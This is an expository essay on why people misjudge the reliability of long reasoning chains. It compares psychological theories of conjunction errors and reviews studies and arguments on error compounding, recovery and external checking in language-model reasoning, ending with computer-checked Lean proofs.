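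The main weakness of the anchoring theory is that it doesn't predict how far people adjust. Yousif and Keil's subjects estimated the chance over 300 marble draws at 38 percent, when the correct answer was 63 percent. If they started from the chance on a single draw, they adjusted it more than a hundredfold and still stopped too low. Anchoring is consistent with that answer, but it would be equally consistent with 5 percent or 60 percent. The theory also needs a rule for which component people start from when the components have different probabilities.

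The blackboard experiment suggests a more specific prediction about arguments. If readers extrapolate from the first few steps, a chain that starts with its most reliable steps should seem more reliable than one with the same reliabilities in reverse order, even though the product of the reliabilities is the same.

### Averaging the components

Another possibility is that people combine the probabilities by *weighted averaging*, with more weight on the lower one:

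estimate = β × p(low) + (1 − β) × p(high)

Here p(low) and p(high) are the lower and higher of the two probabilities, and β is the weight on p(low), between 0.5 and 1. Suppose one box contains 50 percent black marbles and another contains 80 percent. With β = 0.8, the estimate for drawing a black marble from both is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent. The correct answer is 40 percent. A weighted average of two different probabilities is higher than the lower one, so anyone who applies this rule exactly will commit the conjunction fallacy whenever the two differ.

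Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, explain why averaging might come naturally. People without pen and paper tend to consider one piece of information at a time and adjust a running estimate. When they multiply, the right adjustment depends on everything they have considered so far. To multiply by 0.1, they have to subtract 0.81 if the running estimate is 0.9, but 0.45 if it is 0.5. A weighted average is much easier to manage because each component makes its own fixed contribution.

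The researchers tested this idea by changing the format of the problems. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a multiplication problem can be turned into an addition problem. In three experiments, people made smaller errors in the additive format and quickly learned to answer correctly, but they had great difficulty learning to do so in the multiplicative format. On a natural logarithm scale, a step that is 95 percent reliable subtracts about 0.051. Twenty such steps subtract about 1.03, which converts back to 36 percent reliability for the whole chain.

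Nilsson and colleagues directly compared averaging with multiplication in their marble experiments. In the first, 29 students watched 40 draws from each of five boxes, then estimated the chances for single draws and for pairs of draws from different boxes. All but two then watched another 40 draws from each box and estimated again. The extra draws helped them rank the pairs, raising the correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities from 0.41 to 0.62. But they still overestimated the pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 18 in the first round. Their estimates for single draws were only 3 or 4 points too high, so most of the error came from combining the estimates.

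In each of three rounds in the second experiment, 41 students watched 100 draws from each of four boxes. About half judged the pairs from memory. The others could see their earlier estimates for the single draws written on the boxes. Students working from memory overestimated the pairs by an average of 20 points, compared with 8 points for those who could see their estimates.

With β set at 0.8, averaging fitted better than multiplication for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates. Some people seem to know that they should multiply, but do so only if they don't also have to remember the numbers.

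Showing students the estimates had a mixed effect. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who saw them committed the conjunction fallacy in fewer than 10 percent of their judgments, while 6 committed it in more than 90 percent. Students who averaged the estimates did so more consistently when they could see them, and they committed the fallacy more often. Listing the reliability of each step beside a chain of thought might affect raters in the same way.

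Nilsson and colleagues compared only two rules, so their results are better evidence that people don't simply multiply than that they average. Anchoring might have fitted some of the students' answers just as well.

Equally likely components provide the simplest evidence against averaging. The average of 50, 50 and 50 percent is 50 percent, but Fischhoff's subjects gave 34 percent for three spinners that were each half black. Costello and Watts object that if people averaged and also made random errors, their estimates would fall below the lower component at most half the time, so at least half of all judgments should be fallacies. Fisk and Pidgeon found far lower rates in 1996 for some pairs of unlikely events, in one case under 7 percent.

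### Adding up errors instead

Other shortcuts besides averaging also replace multiplication with addition. *Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) used a task structured much like a chain of reasoning. Participants considered a production line with four independent steps. Some saw the chance that each step would go without error, for example 95, 98, 100 and 99 percent, and estimated the chance of an error-free product. Others saw the chance of error at each step, such as 5, 2, 0 and 1 percent, and estimated the chance of at least one error.

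In all but the simplest cases, participants relied on various additive shortcuts, which were surprisingly accurate, though some were more accurate than others. Averaging the four success rates gives a 98 percent chance of an error-free product, when the correct figure is 92 percent. Adding the four chances of error gives an 8 percent chance of an error, which is almost exactly right.

Earlier experiments asked people about risks that accumulate over several years. In one of them, by Doyle in 1997, many participants also added up the yearly risks. Raters who did this would not be overconfident about long chains, since the error rates of twenty steps at 95 percent reliability add up to 100 percent, which makes an error look certain. So people who add when they should multiply do not necessarily overestimate a chain's reliability. Whether they do depends on whether they average the steps or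 accumulate the errors, and perhaps on whether they are thinking about success or failure.

### Random noise

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) argue that people use the right rules of probability but make random mistakes in applying them. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by recalling past occasions and counting those on which it happened. For each occasion, there is a small chance d that the person misreads the memory and counts the event as having happened when it didn't, or the reverse.

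If the event really happened on a proportion P of the occasions, the person correctly counts (1 − d)P of them and wrongly counts d(1 − P) others. On average, then,

mean estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

If each case has a 10 percent chance of being misread (d = 0.1), a true probability of 90 percent becomes an average estimate of 82 percent, 50 percent stays the same, and 10 percent becomes 18 percent. The misreadings don't cancel out because a rare event is absent from most cases, which leaves many more chances to count it wrongly than to miss it. The reverse holds for common events, so noise pulls estimates towards 50 percent. Conjunctive events are often improbable, so people overestimate them even without using a wrong rule.

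Costello and Watts looked for combinations of estimates in which this pull should cancel out. One of them comes from the addition law of probability:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Each side contains two estimates, so the noise shrinks both sides by the same factor and adds 2d to each. In their experiment, 83 people estimated the chances that the weather in Ireland would be cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold", "cloudy or cold" and so on. The two sides differed by less than 1 percentage point on average, which would be a strange coincidence if people used unrelated shortcuts for the four estimates.

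However, this result does not rule out weighted averaging. Suppose people give the larger weight to the less likely component when judging "and", and to the more likely component when judging "or". The two averages then add up to p(low) + p(high), as the addition law requires. Costello and Watts acknowledge that averaging makes the same prediction.

The noise account explains why the fallacy is more common when one event makes the other more likely. Being over 55 raises a man's chance of having had a heart attack, so "heart attack and over 55" is more probable when both statements concern Mr F. than when the age is that of the unrelated Mr G. Its probability is then closer to that of a heart attack alone, so random errors will more often reverse the order of the two estimates.

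The original model could not explain the Linda problem, in which 85 percent of participants committed the conjunction fallacy. If noise affects all estimates equally, a conjunction's average estimate can't exceed that of its component, so people should commit the fallacy at most half the time. Costello and Watts therefore extended the model in 2016 by assuming a higher error rate, d + Δd, for conjunctions, since classifying an occasion as "A and B" takes two decisions instead of one.

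They fitted the extended model to experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson, in which people looked at sets of coloured shapes and estimated probabilities such as the chance that a randomly chosen shape would be a red square. The best fit was d = 0.05 and Δd = 0.04, and estimates for conjunctions did vary more from person to person than estimates for single features. The model's predictions were still some way off in places. When the true chance of a conjunction was 40 percent, the model predicted an average estimate of 42 percent, but people's averages in the two experiments were 50 and 51 percent. More noise would hardly close this gap, because noise can only pull an average towards 50 percent, not past it.

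Nilsson and colleagues found a more serious problem with the random-error explanation. If random errors cause the fallacy, people whose answers fluctuate most should commit it most often. In the first marble experiment, how much people's answers fluctuated was unrelated to how often they committed the fallacy. In the second, the six students who committed it more than 90 percent of the time were the most consistent of those who could see their estimates.

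In the extended model, people can commit the fallacy consistently, but only when the conjunction is nearly as likely as one of its components. For example, two of the boxes in the second experiment had 40 and 65 percent coloured marbles, so the chance of drawing a coloured marble from both was 26 percent. With d = 0.05, the average estimate for the pair would exceed the average estimate for the 40 percent box only if Δd were above 0.26, more than six times the value fitted to the coloured shapes.

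Other evidence gives more support to noise as an explanation. *A Further Examination of the Probability Theory + Variation Model* reports two experiments that tested the model, one of which also compared it with weighted averaging. People committed more fallacies when the order of the questions made their answers noisier, as the model predicts. But their estimates for disjunctions did not show the extra noise that the model requires. Noise probably contributes to the overestimates, but it doesn't seem enough to explain why some people repeatedly make the same large error.

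### Adjusting from the less likely component

*An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) proposes that most people start from the probability of the less likely component and then adjust up or down by a "quasi-random" amount unrelated to the other component. Unlike in simple anchoring, the adjustment can go in the wrong direction. If it goes up, the person judges the joint event more likely than one of its components, which is the conjunction fallacy.

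Fisk and colleagues use an imagined example to show how people might learn to estimate the chance of several things all happening from the least likely one. Three boys play football after school. Colin, the referee, is always there, while Denis comes 20 percent of the time and Peter 85 percent. Colin learns that whether there is a game depends mostly on Denis. If Denis and Peter's attendance is independent, both come 17 percent of the time, so Denis's 20 percent is a good enough estimate. The habit works much less well for large groups. If a game needed twenty boys who each came 95 percent of the time, again independently, the habit would give an estimate of 95 percent, but the true chance would be only 36 percent.

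The researchers tested the theory on 80 people who judged descriptions like Linda's and another 60 who judged pairs of weather events. In both studies, people most often gave the conjunction exactly the same probability as its less likely component. In the weather study, the less likely component accounted for 41 percent of the variation in estimates for conjunctions, and the more likely component for 6 percent.

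That contrast is weaker support than it seems. When Fisk and colleagues simulated judges who followed probability theory perfectly, the less likely component accounted for 55 to 58 percent of the variation and the more likely one for no more than 2 percent. This is because multiplication gives the less likely component more influence. If Denis came 10 percentage points more often, the chance of a game would rise by 8.5 points, but if Peter did, it would rise by only 2. Real people were therefore more influenced by the more likely component than they should have been. Fisk and colleagues suggest that a minority of people start from that component instead, but their separate analysis of each person fits this only loosely. Of the 60 people, 27 detectably relied on the less likely component alone, 3 on the more likely one alone and 5 on both. Neither component had a detectable effect for the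 remaining 25.

The addition law provides a better test. It requires the gap between the less likely component and the conjunction to equal the gap between the disjunction and the more likely component. If both gaps are quasi-random adjustments, they should be unrelated. The gaps were significantly correlated for none of the five descriptions and for only 2 of the 12 weather pairs. Averaging and the noise model both imply a correlation, but Fisk and colleagues concede that large random errors could hide it. They also acknowledge that no single judgment could refute their theory, because people may start from either component and adjust in either direction.

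### Applying the theories to twenty steps

Researchers developed these theories mainly from experiments with two or three components, and the production line had only four, so applying them to longer chains is an extrapolation. The table shows what each theory would imply for a chain in which every step is 95 percent reliable.

| | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chain reliability | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
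| Repeated averaging | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Anchoring on one step | 77–95% | 36–95% | 0.6–95% |
| Noise with d = 0.1 | 72% | 39% | 10% |

A rater who averages the reliabilities of the steps instead of multiplying them will be equally confident in a chain of any length, because the average of any number of 95 percent steps is 95 percent. A rater who anchors on the reliability of a single step will give an estimate somewhere between that figure and the correct one. For a long chain that range is very wide, though it narrows slightly if the rater starts from the product of the first three steps, which is 86 percent.

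The theory of Fisk and colleagues has no row in the table because it doesn't give a definite number. All the steps are equally likely, so the starting point is 95 percent. From there, the estimate can rise by at most 5 points or fall by up to 95, regardless of the number of steps.

For twenty steps, the noise model gives (1 − 0.2) × 35.8 + 10, or about 39 percent. If the model is right, a rater's average estimate is only 3 points too high. Raters would also be too pessimistic about short chains and too optimistic about long ones, switching at about 13 or 14 steps, where chain reliability falls below 50 percent. Their average estimate would never fall below 10 percent, however long the chain.

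But the noise model assumes that people can recall and count past occasions of the whole event, and a rater has none to recall for a new twenty-step argument. The rater might instead form a noisy estimate for each step and multiply them. With d = 0.1, each 95 percent would become 86 percent on average, and twenty of those multiply to only 5 percent. This is not Costello and Watts's procedure, but it shows that noise could make a rater either slightly too confident or far too pessimistic, depending on whether it affects the estimate of the whole argument or of each step.

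Yousif and Keil's marble experiment offers a rough check. The chance of avoiding a red marble was 95 percent on each of twenty draws, and people estimated the chance of avoiding one on all twenty at 61.5 percent on average. This estimate is far below the averaging prediction and far above the noise prediction. It is within the range that anchoring predicts, but that range includes almost any overestimate.

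A mixture of people could also produce that average. If 43 percent of them averaged the probabilities and answered 95 percent, and the rest multiplied correctly and answered 36 percent, the mean would be about 61 percent, though nobody would have given an answer near it. Fischhoff's subjects and the students who could see their estimates did divide roughly this way, so it may be a mistake to look for a single theory. A rater's overall verdict would depend heavily on which group the rater belonged to.

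### When averaging is good enough

In 2009, Juslin, Nilsson and Winman defended averaging as a sensible way to use unreliable information. People rarely know probabilities exactly and often judge them from a few examples. With such noisy inputs, averaging is often about as accurate as following the rules of probability theory. Nilsson and colleagues report that in the 2009 simulations, estimates from averaging correlated with the true probabilities as strongly as estimates from multiplication did. The correlation was highest with β = 0.8, however noisy the inputs were.

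Suppose four events each combine a component that has a probability of 10 or 20 percent with one that has a probability of 80 or 90 percent. If the components are independent, the true probabilities of the four conjunctions are 8, 9, 16 and 18 percent. Weighted averaging with β = 0.8 gives 24, 26, 32 and 34 percent. These estimates are all much too high, but they are in the right order, so averaging still identifies the most likely event. In the first marble experiment, students who averaged also overestimated the pairs, but their estimates correlated with the true probabilities as strongly as those of the students who multiplied.

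This defence depends on comparing events with the same number of components. The reliability of a chain of n steps is gⁿ, where g is the geometric mean of the step reliabilities (the nth root of their product). If two chains have the same length, the one with the higher g is always more reliable. An ordinary average is usually close to g when the steps have similar reliabilities, so it usually ranks the chains correctly too.

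When chains differ in length, g alone is not enough to rank their reliability. A chain of two steps at 90 percent each is 81 percent reliable, and a chain of twenty steps at 95 percent each is 36 percent reliable. Averaging the step reliabilities wrongly ranks the longer chain higher. This mistake occurs even when the reliability of every step is known exactly.

Averaging the reliability of the steps can give a higher estimate when steps are added, even though the chain becomes less reliable. Five steps at 90 percent each have an average reliability of 90 percent and a chain reliability of 59 percent. Adding fifteen steps at 99 percent raises the average to almost 97 percent but lowers the chain reliability to 51 percent. Giving more weight to the weakest steps reduces this effect but does not remove it. With a weight of 0.8 on the 90 percent steps and 0.2 on the 99 percent steps, the estimate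 still rises from 90 to about 92 percent.

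## When multiplying the step probabilities gives the wrong answer

Multiplying step probabilities avoids the overconfidence that comes from averaging them, but it can underestimate how reliable a long chain is. If 95 percent of a model's steps are correct, the chance of a right answer after twenty steps is 36 percent (0.95²⁰) only if the errors are independent, the conclusion depends on every step, the model never repairs a mistake, and nobody else catches one. Real reasoning usually breaks at least one of these conditions, and the right answer is then often much more likely than the product of the step probabilities.

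### Errors that cluster

Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right until it makes a mistake, and a 50 percent chance on each step after that. Across many twenty-step chains, it gets an average of 94.6 percent of steps right. Raising that average to the twentieth power gives a 33 percent chance of an error-free chain, but the actual chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. The estimate is too low because the errors are concentrated in a minority of chains.

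Sinha and colleagues found that language models can become less accurate at each step as a task goes on. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

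To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones the researchers chose. When these were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the more mistakes the models made. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors will probably continue with more errors.

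Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it can't lower the chance of an error-free chain. It does lower overall step accuracy and probably makes recovery less likely.

Not all models behave this way. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that answered directly, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

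### Steps the conclusion does not need

A conclusion may depend on only some of the steps. If twelve of twenty matter and the other eight are side remarks, the chance that all twelve are correct is 0.95¹², or 54 percent.

A chain may also contain two separate arguments for the same conclusion. If each takes ten steps, each has a 60 percent chance of being free of errors, and the chance that at least one is free of errors is 84 percent. If they share their first five steps and then take five different steps each, that chance falls to 73 percent, because a mistake in the shared steps ruins both.

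A chain that contains an error may still reach the right answer by luck. On a yes-or-no question, if the 64 percent of chains with errors were no better than guessing, half of them would give the right answer. Adding the 36 percent without errors gives 68 percent right answers.

### A model of correction

A model can also correct an earlier mistake. Suppose that at each step a correct chain of reasoning goes wrong with probability 0.05, and a wrong one recovers with probability 0.2. Of 1,000 chains, about 950 are correct after one step. After the second step, about 902 of those are still correct and 10 of the 50 wrong ones have recovered, for a total of about 912.

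Write Rₙ for the share of chains that are on the right track after n steps. Then

Rₙ₊₁ = 0.95 × Rₙ + 0.2 × (1 − Rₙ)

The share stops falling when as many chains recover as go wrong. That happens at 800 out of 1,000, when 5 percent of the 800 right chains go wrong (40) and 20 percent of the 200 wrong ones recover (also 40). In general, if a is the chance of going wrong and b the chance of repair, and every chain starts on the right track,

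Rₙ = b / (a + b) + [a / (a + b)] × (1 − a − b)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, leaving b / (a + b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, about 80 percent of chains are right after twenty steps and after a hundred. Multiplying the step probabilities would give 36 percent after twenty steps. The table keeps a at 0.05 and varies b, the chance of repair.

| Chance of repair at each step | Right after 5 steps | Right after 20 steps | Right after 100 steps |
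|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 78% | 41% | 17% |
| 5% | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| 20% | 85% | 80% | 80% |

Repairing errors matters much more in a long chain than in a short one, where it has little effect. Even a 1 percent chance of repairing an error at each step raises the share of right answers after a hundred steps from less than 1 percent to 17 percent.

The chance of repair does not affect chain reliability, the share of chains that have never gone wrong, which is 36 percent after twenty steps. With a 20 percent chance of repair, another 44 percent went wrong at some point and recovered. A rater who rejected every chain with a mistake in it would reject more than half of the chains that end correctly.

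The model overestimates accuracy if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one mistake in five can't be repaired, perhaps because it comes from misreading a question that is never reread. The share of correct chains is then 70 percent after twenty steps and 36 percent after a hundred. It keeps halving about every 83 steps, so the decline is again exponential, but slower. Accuracy in a very long chain therefore depends mainly on the rate of permanent mistakes, which can be far lower than the overall mistake rate.

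Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a similar two-state model for systems that write a proof or program and receive verdicts from a checker. Miranda suggests measuring how often such systems succeed at different lengths and testing whether a curve that allows for recovery fits the results better than pⁿ.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

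In the experiments with marbles and spinners, people gave conjunctions too high a probability. People who know about this error can make the opposite one, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, named the *multiple-stage fallacy* in a 2016 post. They list many stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply the probabilities and get a number that is far too low.

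Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance of passing each. Multiplying these chances gives 1.6 percent, and Silver put the overall chance at 2 percent. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, in which people bet on events, implied 74 percent.

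Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 thought Trump equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90 percent chance of passing each of six stages, or a weak one, with a 10 percent chance. Each stage, considered separately, has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying those six chances gives about 2 percent. But passing the first stage is evidence of strength, and after it the forecaster should be 90 percent sure that Trump is a strong candidate. The chance of passing the second stage, given success at the first, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Given success at all earlier stages, the chance is 89 percent at the third and about 90 percent at each of the last three. The chance of passing all six is therefore about 27 percent.

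These six figures multiply to 27 percent, which is 17 times the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row. After four successes, the same forecaster would put the chance of passing the last two stages at 81 percent, close to the markets' 74 percent. Multiplying the six figures applies the chain rule with the correct inputs, while using 50 percent for every stage ignores what the earlier successes would reveal about the candidate.

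Yudkowsky thinks that people who know they should use conditional probabilities still adjust them too little, because it is hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds. He also writes that people forget there may be several ways to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen, and that they are reluctant to give probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. If thirty stages each have a 99 percent chance, all of them succeed 74 percent of the time. A cautious person who writes 95 percent for each gets 21 percent, and can lower the result further by splitting the stages into more steps.

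For a more extreme case, Yudkowsky pointed to Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In a reply that appears with the post, Kaufman objected that the estimates were already conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, and that the list left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the others. Kaufman also denied wanting cryonics to fail. Kaufman wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

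One commenter thought the criticism still had some merit. Kaufman's figures implied roughly a 3 percent chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen without a mishap. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later stages more likely to succeed too. Adjusting about thirty estimates for every explanation of this kind is daunting, even for someone who knows it is necessary.

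Other commenters complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the difference between a method and the mistakes people make with it, which makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues instead that multiplying gives systematically low answers even with conditional probabilities, though its author was only about 75 percent confident of this.

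A few memorable forecasts can't show how common the mistake is. Silver's is famous because Trump won, and people forget the staged forecasts of unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, the faults are real, and a rater can easily commit the first by counting one doubt many times. For example, a rater whose only serious worry is that the model misread the question might mark down all twenty steps of a chain and then multiply.

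### LeCun's argument about language models

The best-known use of pⁿ against language models comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023. These models are *autoregressive*, which means that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before. LeCun supposed that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The slide, as the trade publication PPC Land quotes it, gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct, "assuming independence of errors", as

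P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1 percent, the chance of a correct answer halves every 693 tokens. A 10,000-token answer, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, would be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. LeCun wrote on his slide that autoregressive models are doomed. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs are bound to err") reproduces a thread in which he added that training can make e smaller but can't remove the problem.

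The algebra is correct, but critics dispute its assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after an error. Miranda lists two more assumptions, that e is the same for every token and that a model never recovers from an error.

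Much depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If every false statement counts, the formula gives the chance of an error-free text, not of a right answer. Suppose instead that only fatal mistakes count, meaning those after which the final answer will be wrong. Then the chain rule gives an exact result as long as the risk can vary from token to token:

P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

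This product doesn't have to approach zero. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves with each token, the risks add up to less than 10 percent, so at least 90 percent of answers are correct at any length. The product approaches zero only if the sum of the risks grows without limit, as it does when e is constant. So LeCun's conclusion requires both that each token brings some risk of fatal error and that this risk doesn't fade too quickly as the answer goes on.

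LeCun's formula has predicted later results poorly. Developers trained models to write long chains of thought before answering, and this made them better at long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the sum of the numbers assigned to them. Models that had to answer directly, including the very large DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a single uncorrected error makes the sum wrong, GPT-5 left at most about one such error per 10,000 words. These were 2025 models, and adding numbers from a list is easy to check along the way.

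LeCun still makes the criticism. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports a debate in which the technical basis of autoregressive models was still the main target.

### Does accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer?

Error accumulation is hard to measure because long chains differ from short ones in more than length. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this with 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge or choice of strategy. They trained small models on long chains of thought written by a stronger model, then tested them on these problems. After 8,000 training examples, most models wrote much longer answers and got more of them wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30 percent.

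Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to accumulating errors. But they compared the same problems at different stages of training, and training may have made the individual steps worse as well as more numerous. A model trained on 8,000 examples often restated the same equation and repeated similar mistakes. With more examples, accuracy gradually recovered and the answers became shorter. Comparing five-operation and fifteen-operation problems at a single stage of training would test compounding more directly.

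In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a wrong first step, using 60 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They treated everything up to the first "Alternatively" as the model's first step, and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was on average 40 percent lower. The gap remained when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty, at 43 percent for the hardest group and 33 percent for the easiest. Without that grouping, the gap could have arisen without any error spreading, because hard questions tend to produce both bad first steps and wrong final answers.

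They also planted errors, so that differences in problem difficulty could not explain the results. They took a correct solution by the model, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and gave it back to the model as its own first step. In some runs they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8 percent of the time after the correct version and 28.5 percent after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 71.4 and 37.0 percent. The models sometimes recovered from the planted errors, but much less often than the usual claims about self-correction suggest.

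*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, by Zhou, Rong and Lin (November 2026), found that a wrong answer inserted into good reasoning did little harm if the model could keep reasoning. At 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to admit an error and adopt a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6 percent of the time when it could keep reasoning, compared with 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence.

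The two results are compatible. Zhou's model still had its own correct reasoning to return to, while in Liao's experiment the doctored solution was all the reasoning the model had. Zhou's team also used generally easier problems. The two-state model therefore simplifies considerably by using a single repair rate for all mistakes.

Ordinary chains can also end up right or wrong after the same opening steps. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut chains off three-quarters of the way through and had the model finish them again. Across five models and four sets of problems, the model repeated a right answer between 45 and 96 percent of the time, and a wrong one between 14 and 62 percent of the time. Many chains that ended in a wrong answer were therefore not bound to reach it at the three-quarter mark, although some of them would have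 changed to a different wrong answer.

Accuracy can fall with length even if errors aren't accumulating. Researchers often stop chains at various lengths and record how many of the unfinished ones have the right answer at that point. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so those still running are increasingly the ones on hard problems. If three of four chains have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75 to 50 percent, although no answer has changed.

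Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of finished chains dropping out from real changes in the answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The loss of finished chains lowered it by 24.4 points, while accuracy among the chains that continued rose by 20.0 points. In every setting where accuracy among unfinished chains fell, the loss of finished chains explained the fall. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the chains that continued improved by 7.9 points, but the uncertainty range included a small decline.

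Models sometimes reach a right answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the smaller model had the correct answer and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The model kept the answer all four times at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. If every step carried the same small risk of losing the answer, the losses would be spread much more evenly across problems.

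An ideal rule that stopped each chain at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. So it is reasonable to distrust a model's longest chains when they are often wrong, but mainly because length is a sign of a hard problem. These models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Computer-checked proofs

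An external checker can stop errors from compounding altogether. Suppose a model writes one step at a time, and a checker accepts every correct step and rejects a fraction c of the wrong ones. After a rejection the model tries again. If each attempt is correct with probability p, a step that the checker accepts is correct with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time (p) and a checker catches 50 percent of its wrong steps (c), accepted steps are 97.4 percent reliable, and a chain of twenty has a 59 percent chance of being free of errors. Raising c to 90 percent raises that chance to 90 percent. With c at 100 percent, an accepted chain of any length is free of errors, even if the model gets only 1 percent of its attempts right, though it then needs an average of 100 attempts per step.

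Computer-checked proofs come very close to this limit. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program called the kernel checks every logical step. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents and a researcher wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the project's software, puts the number of intermediate theorems at 29,500.

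If each of those theorems had been 99.99 percent likely to be right and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been about 5 percent. A 90 percent chance would have required an error rate of no more than about one in 280,000 theorems. Because the kernel checked each proof, the agents could make any number of failed attempts.

In a later run that Martin describes, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They started from a list of 60 statements, including the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first. A checker doesn't guarantee progress, though. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

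The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in Lean, which its staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve.

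That is about one for every 440 pages. If errors of that kind occurred independently at that rate, the chance of 15,000 pages containing none would be about 2 in a million billion. Yet the classification is true. Multiplication is a sensible way to estimate whether the published proof was flawless, but it gives a badly wrong estimate of whether the conclusion was right.

The most substantial of the 34 problems concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that nothing is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof relied on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem was still correct, and Axiom proved it another way. Mathematicians often have more reasons for believing a result than the steps of one written proof, so a result can still hold when a step in its proof is false. Experts had also examined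 the classification for decades, so its record is a poor guide to the error rate in reasoning a model has just written.

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations (separate definitions and statements) in the Lean version. Even at one error per million declarations, an unchecked text of that size would have only a 13 percent chance of being free of errors.

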